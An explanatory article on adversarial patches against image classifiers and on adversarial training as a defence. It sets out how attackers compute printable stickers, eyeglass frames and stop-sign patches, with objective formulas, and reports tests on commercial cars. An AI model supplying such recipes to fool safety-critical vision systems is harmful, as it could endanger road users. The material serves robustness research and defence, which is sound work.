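# Training image classifiers to resist adversarial patches and other worst-case changes

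## Background: classifiers, patches and the worst case

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image, often a printed sticker, whose pixels someone has computed to make an image classifier give the wrong label. For example, a classifier may label a stop sign "speed limit" when it has such a sticker on it, although a person would still see a stop sign. Researchers have studied these patches since 2017, and many are looking for classifiers that stay correct wherever the patch is placed and whatever it shows. This work grew out of older research on image changes too faint for people to notice, and most of its methods come from that research.

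### What a classifier computes

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue brightness values between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness), so a 32 × 32 colour image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Its output is a probability for each label on a fixed list, and the label with the highest probability is its answer. Nearly all classifiers in this field are neural networks, which compute the probabilities through layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function between the layers.

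Training sets the weights using images with known labels and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is for one image. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of images.

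An attacker can use the same calculation to increase the loss by holding the weights fixed, taking the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changing the pixels accordingly. If this works, the result is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed so that a classifier gets it wrong although a person would still label it correctly.

### From spam filters to stickers

The idea of designing inputs to fool a classifier is older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early cases to 1988 and to 2004, when researchers defeated the linear classifiers inside spam filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues and, separately, Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradients to find such inputs. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example" and showed that deep networks for image recognition were vulnerable too, often to changes the eye could not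 detect.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to a single step. They computed the gradient once, kept only the sign of each entry, and moved every pixel value up or down by the same tiny amount according to that sign. A change about as large as the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file switched the output of GoogLeNet, a leading network at the time, from "panda" to "gibbon".

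Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. They pointed out that many systems run with nobody checking each input, so an attacker has little reason to hide the change. They printed a sticker and laid it on a table next to a banana. The network VGG16 had labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence, but with the sticker in view it output "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker was a universal patch, which is computed to work on many images, so an attacker can use it without knowing the scene in advance. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, computed small universal patches that covered about 2% of the pixels and none of the main object. These patches changed the label in 78.9% of their trials on ImageNet photographs.

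### Two attack sets

Whether a classifier withstands every attack depends on what counts as an attack. Researchers define this with an attack set, also called a threat model, which contains all the altered versions of each image that the attacker could produce. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) defined the attack set before choosing a training method because they wanted a guarantee against a whole class of attacks rather than a remedy for known attacks.

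The older attack set consists of norm-bounded perturbations. The attacker may change every pixel value, but none of them by more than a small budget ε:

x′ = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i

A common budget for small colour images is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The largest single change is the L∞ norm of δ, hence the name. Other norms give other versions of the set. Bounding the L2 norm, for instance, limits the sum of the squared changes.

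With a patch the attacker changes few pixels but can set them to anything. Let m be the mask, an array that holds 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and let d be the content of the patch. Then the patched image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ d

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Outside the patch the original image survives untouched, and inside it only d remains. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, use this formula with a square mask and with every value of d free between 0 and 1. (Some papers write the mask the other way round, with 0 inside the patch. The set of images is the same.)

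The attacker chooses the patch's position as well as its content. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) limited the attack to a rectangle of fixed size because physical attacks tend to take this form. Stickers on a stop sign look like ordinary vandalism, whereas a poster over the whole sign would arouse suspicion. They simulated the sticker on the digital image and left out printing, lighting and camera angle. This makes their simulated attacker somewhat stronger than a real one, whose patch has to work after being printed and photographed.

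Small differences in the attack set can change what an accuracy figure measures. A patch over the digits of a speed-limit sign removes the information a person would need, so a wrong answer there is not a fault in the classifier. Rao and colleagues therefore kept their 8 × 8 patches off the central 10 × 10 pixels of each 32 × 32 image, which leaves 336 of the 625 possible positions. Other groups allow every position, so accuracy figures from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable, even when the patch and the images are the same size.

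### A linear example

A classifier that computes a weighted sum can show how both attacks work. This one has 3,072 inputs, all equal to 0.5. Half of its weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01, and it adds a constant of 0.5 to the sum. The weighted inputs cancel, so the score is 0.5, which the classifier labels "stop sign" because the score is positive.

An attacker with a budget of 8/255 per input lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change reduces the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but the 3,072 changes together reduce it by 0.96. The score drops to −0.46 and the label flips.

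Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general rule that the score can shift by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. The possible shift grows as images get larger, even though the budget per input stays fixed. Random noise of the same strength shifts the score far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. If the attacker tossed a coin for the direction of each change, the score would typically move by roughly 0.017, about 55 times less than under the attack. Good accuracy on noisy images is therefore weak evidence of good accuracy in the worst case.

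An 8 × 8 colour patch can produce the same total shift. It covers 64 pixels, or 192 values, and the attacker can move each value from 0.5 to 0 or 1, which gives a shift of 192 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.96. The patch changes one-sixteenth of the inputs but moves each of them about sixteen times as far. It works equally well in every position in this toy classifier because all the weights have the same size, but in a trained network some positions are much more vulnerable than others.

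Real linear classifiers fail in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and measured an error rate of 1.6%. When they let each pixel change by 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, the error rate rose to 99%. People can still read the changed digits, which are almost pure black and white to begin with. The researchers argued that deep networks fail because they, too, behave almost linearly over short distances, and cited the success of their one-step attack as evidence.

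### Why nobody can try every patch

An 8 × 8 square fits into a 32 × 32 image in 25 × 25 = 625 positions. The square has 192 values, three per pixel, and each can take one of 256 levels in an ordinary image file. That makes 256¹⁹², or about 10⁴⁶², possible contents for every position, which is too many for any computer to list.

Even a small patch can have too many variants to test them all. A single pixel has about 17 million possible colours and 1,024 possible positions, so a tester with enough time could run all 17 billion cases for one image. A patch of 2 × 2 pixels has about 10²⁹ possible contents, before counting positions. Larger images make the problem worse. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) assumes a patch of 39 × 39 pixels on a 224 × 224 photograph, which gives the patch 4,563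 free values.

Almost all of this size comes from the content. The 625 positions are few enough for a program to go through one by one, and the proofs that cover every patch of a given size depend on that.

### The training objective

Since nobody can list the attacks, training has to aim at the worst of them. Write A(x) for the attack set of an image x, y for its true label, w for the weights, f for the classifier and L for the loss. In this notation, the objective of Mądry and colleagues is

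min over w of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f(x′; w), y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each image, the maximum selects the allowed version with the highest loss. E averages this worst loss over all images, and the minimum selects the weights that make the average as small as possible. The goal is a classifier that gives the right answer for every allowed patch. For a single image, Saha and colleagues write this condition as a requirement that the output equal y for every x′ in A(x).

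A low enough worst-case loss guarantees that most images are safe from every allowed patch. When the cross-entropy loss is below 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, the classifier gives the true label more than half of the probability, so it chooses that label. If the maximum loss over all allowed patches is below 0.693 for an image, no allowed patch can make the classifier get that image wrong. If these maxima average 0.0693, at most one image in ten can have a maximum of 0.693 or more, so at least nine in ten are safe.

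This reasoning requires the true maximum loss, which nobody has in practice. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), increases the loss in small steps and may stop at a point that is not the highest. If it does, training uses a value that is too low, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The maximum is also inside the average, so each image is paired with the patch that is worst for that image. A universal patch is the same for all images, so it cannot raise the average loss more than the worst image-specific patches do. For this reason Rao and colleagues trained against image-specific patches, even though a universal patch is more practical for an attacker who has to print it.

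### Datasets and measures of accuracy

Researchers report their results as shares of a test set, a collection of labelled images that they keep out of training. Four datasets recur in work on patches:

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing, according to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*.
- ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, usually in 1,000 classes, which researchers often crop to 224 × 224 pixels.
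- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has 43 classes of road sign. The number of test images differs from paper to paper.
- LISA is a set of American traffic signs. Wu and colleagues tested on 40 stop signs from it, so a single sign moves their accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a given attack. Some papers instead report robust test error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that the label stays correct under every attack in the attack set.

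Researchers want to know the accuracy under the worst possible attack, which lies somewhere between certified and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can only overstate it, and often does, because a stronger attack may exist. NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, and calls for tests with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Certified accuracy can only understate the worst-case accuracy, because an image without a proof may still be safe.

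The gap between robust and certified accuracy can be wide. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a 50-layer network inside a defence that blanks out parts of the image before classifying it. The attacker could place one square patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. On 2,000 GTSRB images, clean accuracy was 93.7%, robust accuracy was 85.7% and certified accuracy was 60.0%. This means that 1,200 images were provably safe from any such patch, 514 withstood the attack but had no proof, and 286 got a wrong label under the attack. The patches were computed against the bare network, without the blanking step, so the attack was not adaptive and 85.7% is probably too high. An attack on the whole defence could cause errors on some of the 514 images, but on none of the 1,200.

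## How an attacker computes and prints a patch

An attacker who edits an image file controls every value that reaches the classifier, but when an attacker prints a patch, the printer shifts its colours and a camera photographs it from some distance and angle. Attackers therefore include these changes in the computation and look for a patch that works under many of them.

### Averaging over positions, sizes and angles

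The sticker that made VGG16 label a banana "toaster" came from a computation of this kind. Brown and colleagues chose a target label ŷ, in this case "toaster", and searched for the patch content p that solves

p̂ = arg max over p of E₍ₓ,ₗ,ₜ₎ [ log P(ŷ | paste(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here x is a random photograph from a training set, l is a random position in it, and t is a random rotation and scaling. The function paste rotates and scales the patch by t and places it over the photograph at l. P is the probability that the classifier then gives to the target label. The logarithm of this probability is the negative of the cross-entropy loss for that label, so the attacker is lowering the loss for a wrong label.

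The attacker cannot compute the average over all photographs and placements exactly, so they draw a few at random, paste the patch into each, and take the gradient of the average log-probability with respect to the patch's pixels. They improve the patch by taking a small step along the gradient, then repeat the process with new random draws. The method is a variant of expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues had used to make 3D-printed objects that fool classifiers.

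The average is higher for a patch that works fairly well in every view than for one that works very well in most views but fails badly in the rest. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 0.99 in nine views out of ten and 0.001 in the tenth. Its average log-probability is −0.70. A second patch that gives 0.6 in all ten views has an average of −0.51, so the search selects it, and "toaster" is the top label in every view. The search also eliminates patterns that depend on exact alignment with the pixel grid, because they fail in most of the random views. To a classifier, a photo of the printed sticker is then roughly equivalent to another random view.

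This protects the patch only against the changes that the attacker includes. Brown and colleagues varied position, size and angle but did not account for the colours a printer can reproduce. They suggested this might be why the printed patch fooled a third-party phone app only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

The toaster demonstration was a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the classifier's weights. Brown and colleagues computed the sticker on five ImageNet networks at once, including VGG16. They also ran a black-box test, in which the attacker doesn't know the target network's weights, by computing a patch on four networks and trying it on the fifth. They tested each patch size on 400 photographs, placing the patch at random positions. As a control they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which did much worse than the computed patches. Their explanation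 is that a photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so a network learns to pick out the most conspicuous object, and the patch is more conspicuous to it than any real object.

### Eyeglass frames

Printed attacks of this type are slightly older than the toaster sticker. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face recognition, where the labels are people's names, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). They first changed whole faces digitally and found that an average change of 1.7 brightness steps per pixel was enough to fool the system. Printing and scanning such a change introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, so the attack would not have survived printing.

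They therefore confined the attack to the frames of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6.5% of the pixels, and allowed any colour there. For an attacker who wants to pass as a particular person, they minimised

Σ over x in X of L(f(x + r), target) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

where X is a set of photographs of the attacker, r is the change to the frames, and κ₁ and κ₂ are fixed weights. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low gives smooth colours, which a camera captures more faithfully than sharp contrasts. NPS, the non-printability score, multiplies a pixel's distances from 30 colours that the printer can produce, and adds up the results over all pixels. The product is near zero as soon as the pixel is close to any one of the 30. During the search the program also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four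 degrees, because glasses move on a face.

The researchers printed the frames on photo paper for about 22 cents a pair and glued them to real glasses. Three of them wore the frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera, and two networks that could recognise 10 and 143 people classified the photographs. Attackers who only wanted to avoid recognition succeeded in 80% to 100% of the photographs. Impersonating a randomly chosen person was less reliable. It worked in every photograph for two of the six pairings of attacker and target, in about 88% for two more, and in about 16% for the last two. Real systems often reject answers whose probability is below a threshold. When the researchers added a threshold, the two middle rates fell to 48% and 75%, and the lowest two fell to zero.

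One attacker could not fool the smaller network until he wore larger frames that covered 10% of the image. The researchers suspect the network had learned to associate glasses with him, because he was the only person wearing them in its training photographs.

All of these attacks used the network's weights. Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service that returned only its three most probable names with confidence scores. All four of their impersonations succeeded, taking between 25 and 134 queries on average, but they used image files and did not print the frames. The same group later described more robust and less conspicuous frames in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019).

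### Stickers on a stop sign

A camera in a moving car sees a sign from many more distances and angles than an office camera sees a face. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, computed stickers for this situation. They minimised

λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E [ L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), ŷ) ]

The mask M confines the change δ to the stickers, and the first term keeps that change small. The average E runs over pictures xᵢ of the sign, and Tᵢ tilts and resizes the stickers to match each picture. Some pictures were real photographs taken at different distances, angles and lighting, and others were synthetic variations. The researchers included the real photographs because simulating only rotation and brightness may miss some physical effects.

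To decide where the stickers should go, the researchers first let the change cover the whole sign, but added a penalty that drove it to zero for most pixels. The pixels that still changed marked the areas where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then placed masks in the shape of graffiti or abstract art over those areas and ran the search again.

The researchers had trained both target classifiers themselves, so they knew the weights. One classifier recognised American signs with 91% accuracy. The other recognised German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and reached 95.7%. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the speed limit the attacker had chosen.

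| Attack on the stop sign | Classifier | Success in stationary photographs | Success in video from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | American signs | 66.7% | not tested |
| Abstract-art stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary tests covered only 15 combinations of distance and angle, so each photograph accounts for almost seven percentage points. The graffiti failed five times, four of them at a distance of five feet. For the video tests, the researchers drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame.

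They also cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it, which a car's software has to do itself. With partly random crops, the abstract-art stickers made the American classifier output the chosen speed limit in 70% of cases and the German one in 60%. Other researchers later used both the eyeglass frames and the stickers to test defences.

### One image, one object or any scene

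These attacks differ in how many images a single patch has to work in. The toaster sticker is a universal patch, which has to work in any scene. The glasses have to work in many photographs of one wearer, and the stop-sign stickers in many photographs of one kind of sign. An image-specific patch has to work in only one image.

The more images a patch has to work on, the larger it usually has to be. Brown and colleagues contrast their sticker with a result by Su and colleagues, who changed a single pixel in each CIFAR-10 image and made a classifier mislabel most of them. Su's group could pick a different pixel and colour for each image and accepted any wrong label. A patch needs far more area if it has to make an unfamiliar network output "toaster" wherever it is placed in any photograph.

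A patch computed for a single image is of little use in print, because a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. Such a patch is mainly used to train and test classifiers against the worst case.

### Ordinary stickers in chosen places

An attacker may not need to compute the patch's pattern. Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, used ordinary cartoon-like stickers and searched only for the position and angle at which to place them on a face. A classifier that withstands every patch of the sticker's size and shape also withstands the sticker.

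This was a black-box attack, in which the attacker submits pictures and reads the labels and their probabilities. The researchers kept stickers off the eyes and mouth because covering them might trigger a check for a live face. These forbidden areas leave gaps in the search space, so the researchers did not use gradients. They started with 120 random placements, kept the better ones, generated new placements near them or by combining them, and repeated this up to 30 times.

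Searching near good placements works because successful ones lie close together. Wei and colleagues tried every permitted position on 2,000 faces from two datasets. Of the faces that the sticker could disguise, 96.5% in one dataset and 97.8% in the other had successful positions that formed clusters. Because of this clustering, a sticker still works if someone puts it on slightly crooked or a few millimetres off. The attacker also avoids the printer problem, because the sticker already exists.

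In digital tests with three stickers and three networks, the networks mislabeled between 43% and 82% of faces after several hundred queries per face. The attack made the network output one particular other person for 30% to 51% of faces, even though the target was always the network's second choice and so probably the easiest one. On real faces moving in front of a camera, the attack succeeded in 98.46% of video frames at best. Choosing only the sticker's position is therefore enough to fool a network on many faces, but choosing its content is clearly stronger where the two can be compared, since the computed eyeglass frames succeeded in nearly all of Sharif's digital tests.

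### Vision transformers and the effect of placement

The early attacks targeted convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into a grid of squares, often 16 × 16 pixels each, and can combine information from all the squares in every layer.

This design has not removed the weakness. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, adapted a method for hiding people from convolutional networks and used it on four transformers that decide whether a picture shows a person. The share of people that a transformer missed depended strongly on its pretraining, the first round of training on a large general dataset:

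- 40.04% after pretraining with labels on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet
- 65.17% for DINOv3, a newer version of a method that learns from images without labels
- 66.40% after pretraining with labels on the ordinary ImageNet
- 99.97% for the original DINO

The researchers computed a separate patch for each transformer, so these figures show that the technique carries over from one type of network to another, but they provide little evidence about whether a single printed patch would. The patches were also 30% to 60% of the image size, large enough that they could have hidden some people simply by covering them. Cools and colleagues left a comparison with random patches to future work, so nobody knows how much of the effect comes from the computed content.

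Much smaller patches can succeed if the attacker chooses the position well. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested patches of 32 × 32 pixels on traffic sign images from GTSRB, scaled to 224 × 224 pixels, so each patch covered 2% of the image. They chose the position with Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that contribute most to the score for a label. They computed this map on a separate network that stood in for the target.

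| Transformer | Position from the map | Centre of the image | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.54% | 41.51% | 1.30% |
| ViT-B/32 | 97.12% | 95.09% | 11.08% |
| ViT-L/14 | 90.89% | 56.02% | 13.87% |

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Patches in random positions almost never fool the first transformer, but a patch in a better position fools it nine times out of ten, so testing only random positions would be misleading. Some of the successes may not show a weakness in the classifier, because a patch in the middle of a sign can cover the symbol that a person would also need to see.

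Larger patches also succeed more often. Kazoom and colleagues attacked a convolutional network on ImageNet photographs and measured success rates of 19% for 8 × 8 patches, 80% for 16 × 16 and 98% for 32 × 32. All of these tests were digital. They call their attack black-box, but the loss used to create the patch includes the target classifier's output, so the attacker needs access to at least that output.

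### From the laboratory to cars on sale

An attacker rarely has the weights of a car's software and cannot crop its pictures by hand. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how well published attacks work under these conditions. They drove four car models from leading brands, all from 2023 or 2024, past stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour signs with stickers on them. They computed the stickers on two publicly available networks using three published methods, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, hoping they would also work on the cars' unknown software.

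The researchers combined three methods, two networks and five pairings of car and sign, and tried each of the 30 combinations three times. In 28 of them, the car displayed the correct sign every time. In the other two, both on the stop-sign function of the same car, the attack worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original publications, which transferred the attacks between academic models.

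Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the cars' memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, so its chances at each moment are multiplied together. An attack with a 50% chance at each of five moments hides the sign only about 3% of the time.

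Earlier studies averaged success over all video frames, which conceals this problem. When Wang's group repeated the method of Eykholt and colleagues with full knowledge of the target network, it hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% of frames at distances of five to ten metres. Taking the car's memory into account, the researchers estimate a success rate of 6.6% over the car's whole approach to the sign. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that is not there, because the attack has to succeed at only one moment. In the example with five moments, a fake sign would register 97% of the time.

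Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two of the attacks fooled had it. Differences between the cars' software and the networks used to compute the stickers probably matter too. The low test speed may also have favoured the cars. The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, which gives a car about 22 seconds to recognise a sign from 50 metres away, compared with less than four at 30 miles per hour.

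These attacks also differ from the rest of the work described here because they try to stop a detector from finding the sign at all. The other work concerns classifiers, which receive a picture of an object and have to name it. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes another attack on detection, demonstrated in August 2026, in which a car was wrapped in a computed pattern to confuse a licence-plate camera. The pattern's designer says it worked.

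For classification, the closest evidence from a real car is *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, even though the researchers did not have access to its software. This result and the two successes of Wang's group show that some commercial cars have been vulnerable to printed attacks. No published attack has yet worked across car models in general.

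## Adversarial training against small changes to every pixel

In adversarial training, the program attacks the current classifier before each weight update, then trains it on the attacked images. Researchers developed the method for norm-bounded perturbations. In that form it does little against patches such as stickers, but training against them uses the same procedure with a different attack.

### The loop, step by step

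Most later work copies the version by Mądry and colleagues, which uses projected gradient descent (PGD) as its inner search. For each batch of labelled training images, it does the following:

1. Add a random change to each image, between −ε and ε in every entry.
2. Holding the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every value up or down by a small step α, according to the sign of its gradient.
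4. If a value is now more than ε away from the original, put it back at the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2 until the search has taken k steps.
6. Update the weights as in ordinary training, but on the changed images.

Steps 2 to 4 fit into one formula, in which Π stands for the projection and t counts the steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ; w), y)) )

On CIFAR-10, Mądry's group used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Suppose one pixel has a red value of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255. With this budget the value has to stay between 112 and 128. Its first three steps might look like this:

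| | Sign of the gradient | Value after the move | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | | 125 | 125 |
| Step 1 | + | 127 | 127 |
| Step 2 | + | 129 | 128 |
| Step 3 | − | 126 | 126 |

The sign can flip in step 3 because the other 3,071 values of the image have also changed, and this value's effect depends on them. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues can't adjust to such a flip, because it moves the value straight to 112 or 128.

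In these experiments, an ordinarily trained network had 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. After adversarial training, the same type of network reached 45.8% robust accuracy under that attack, but its clean accuracy fell to 87.3%.

The method depends on PGD finding a loss close to the true maximum. To check this, Mądry's group ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different images, far apart, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The group concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to find a much higher loss. They acknowledged that an isolated point with a much higher loss could still exist, since random restarts would probably miss it.

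### Why training on the worst image lowers the worst-case loss

Step 6 treats the attacked image as fixed, although a change in the weights also changes which attack is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this. If exactly one allowed change δ* gives the highest loss at the current weights, then the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss at δ*:

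∇w [ max over δ of L(w, δ) ] = ∇w L(w, δ*)

Close to the current weights, δ* remains the worst attack, so the worst-case loss and the loss at δ* change together.

A toy classifier with a single weight w and two possible attacks illustrates this. Attack A gives a loss of 2 + w and attack B a loss of 1 − w. At w = 0 the worst attack is A, with a loss of 2. Training on A lowers w, say to −0.1, and the worst-case loss drops to 1.9. If the inner search had returned B instead, training would have raised w, say to 0.1, reducing the loss under B to 0.9 but increasing the worst-case loss to 2.1.

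In practice the inner search is never exact, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that the weight update can be misleading if the search ends far below the maximum, and that people usually stop the search after a few steps. As a partial answer, Mądry and colleagues had argued that if PGD finds only a local maximum, the update still lowers the loss for that attack, which is some progress if the attack fools the network.

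Even when the search finds a worst-case attack exactly, training on it can raise the worst-case loss if several attacks tie for worst. Mądry's group had stated that the gradient at any one of the tied attacks gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. A simple case with two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Let the losses under two attacks be 1 + 2u + v and 1 − u + v, which are equal at u = v = 0. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the first attack moves u to −0.2 and v to −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss rises from 1 to 1.1. The same step on the second attack alone also gives a worst-case loss of 1.1. Lowering only v would reduce both losses, but the program has to know both attacks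 to find that direction.

Latorre and colleagues combine the gradients of several attacks, and on CIFAR-10 their method gained robustness faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks with rectified linear units and batch normalisation, two very common components, and they say current theory can't explain why. The case for PGD training therefore rests mainly on experiments.

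### What the inner search costs

An ordinary weight update needs one forward pass, which computes the output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each PGD step adds another pair, so training with seven steps needs eight pairs per batch.

The exact increase in computation depends on the details of the training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the operations for ten PGD steps with TRADES, a popular variant whose loss also compares the network's outputs for the clean and attacked images. One update took as much computation as 27 forward passes, compared with three for ordinary training. That is nine times as much, rather than eleven or more, because the backward passes used to search for the attack don't compute gradients for the weights.

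Much of the early training time had other causes. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, ran the code of Mądry's group on their own hardware and measured a training time of 83 hours. They then trained a different network with seven-step PGD and sped this up in two standard ways, by raising and then lowering the learning rate and by using lower-precision arithmetic. This network reached 45% robust accuracy in about 17 minutes.

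### Single-step training and its collapse

Replacing PGD with a single step of size ε saves time. Mądry's group trained a CIFAR-10 network this way. Its accuracy was 95.1% under the single-step attack, higher than its 90.3% on unaltered images, but 0.0% under PGD. The single-step attack produces a narrow set of changes, and the network had learned to handle only those.

Wong and colleagues found that starting from a random point largely fixes the method. They trained several networks to resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and tested each with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

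| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The single-step runs took about 12 minutes each, and the PGD run took 69. The two runs that ended at zero suffered what Wong's group call catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero during training, even on the training images. Someone who watches only the clean accuracy, or the accuracy under the single-step attack, won't notice. The program can catch the collapse by periodically running PGD on a small batch and stopping when accuracy plunges. This kept the run in the first row from ending at zero, but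 it reached only 38.86% robust and 71.14% clean accuracy.

The reasons for the collapse are less clear. Wong's group suspect that the training images cover too little of the attack set. A single full step from the original image moves each value by exactly ε or not at all, so the network never trains on changes in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that a random start helps because it makes the final change smaller on average. Over a shorter distance, the loss is closer to a straight line, which is what a single step assumes. The same paper reports that the collapse returns at larger budgets even with a random start.

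Wong's group conclude that adversarial training does not need a strong attack. Their evidence includes small networks for handwritten digits, where a program can compute the exact worst case. For changes of up to 0.1 of the brightness range, the program proved 96.8% of images safe after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. On CIFAR-10, though, the network trained with seven steps was 4.6 percentage points ahead of the best one trained with a single step.

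### Robustness that fades late in training

PGD training can also fail, but more slowly. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that robust accuracy on test images can fall when adversarial training continues for a long time, whereas ordinary networks usually keep improving or at least get no worse. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry's group, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which came halfway through the 200 passes over the training data. It fell to 48.6% by the end, even though the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 37.3% to 14.5%.

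The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point in training when the network performed best. Rice and colleagues found that this matched the gains of nearly all the newer training methods they examined. TRADES had reported 56.6% accuracy under the same kind of attack, which many saw as a clear advance, but that result also relied on early stopping. When Rice's group ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy was 49.4%. The group's own peak figures are slightly too high because they used the test images to choose which weights to keep. Smaller networks and the usual remedies for overfitting did not beat early stopping. Training with additional unlabelled images sometimes did, but its results varied a lot from one training pass to the next.

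Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the training objective itself is flawed. The inner search looks for the image with the highest cross-entropy loss, but the network may still classify that image correctly. For example, a network with ten labels might be given two attacked versions of an image. In the first, it gives the true label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, so its answer is correct with a loss of 2.21. In the second, it gives the true label 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51, so its answer is wrong even though the loss is only 0.71. A perfect search for the highest loss would return the first version and miss the error.

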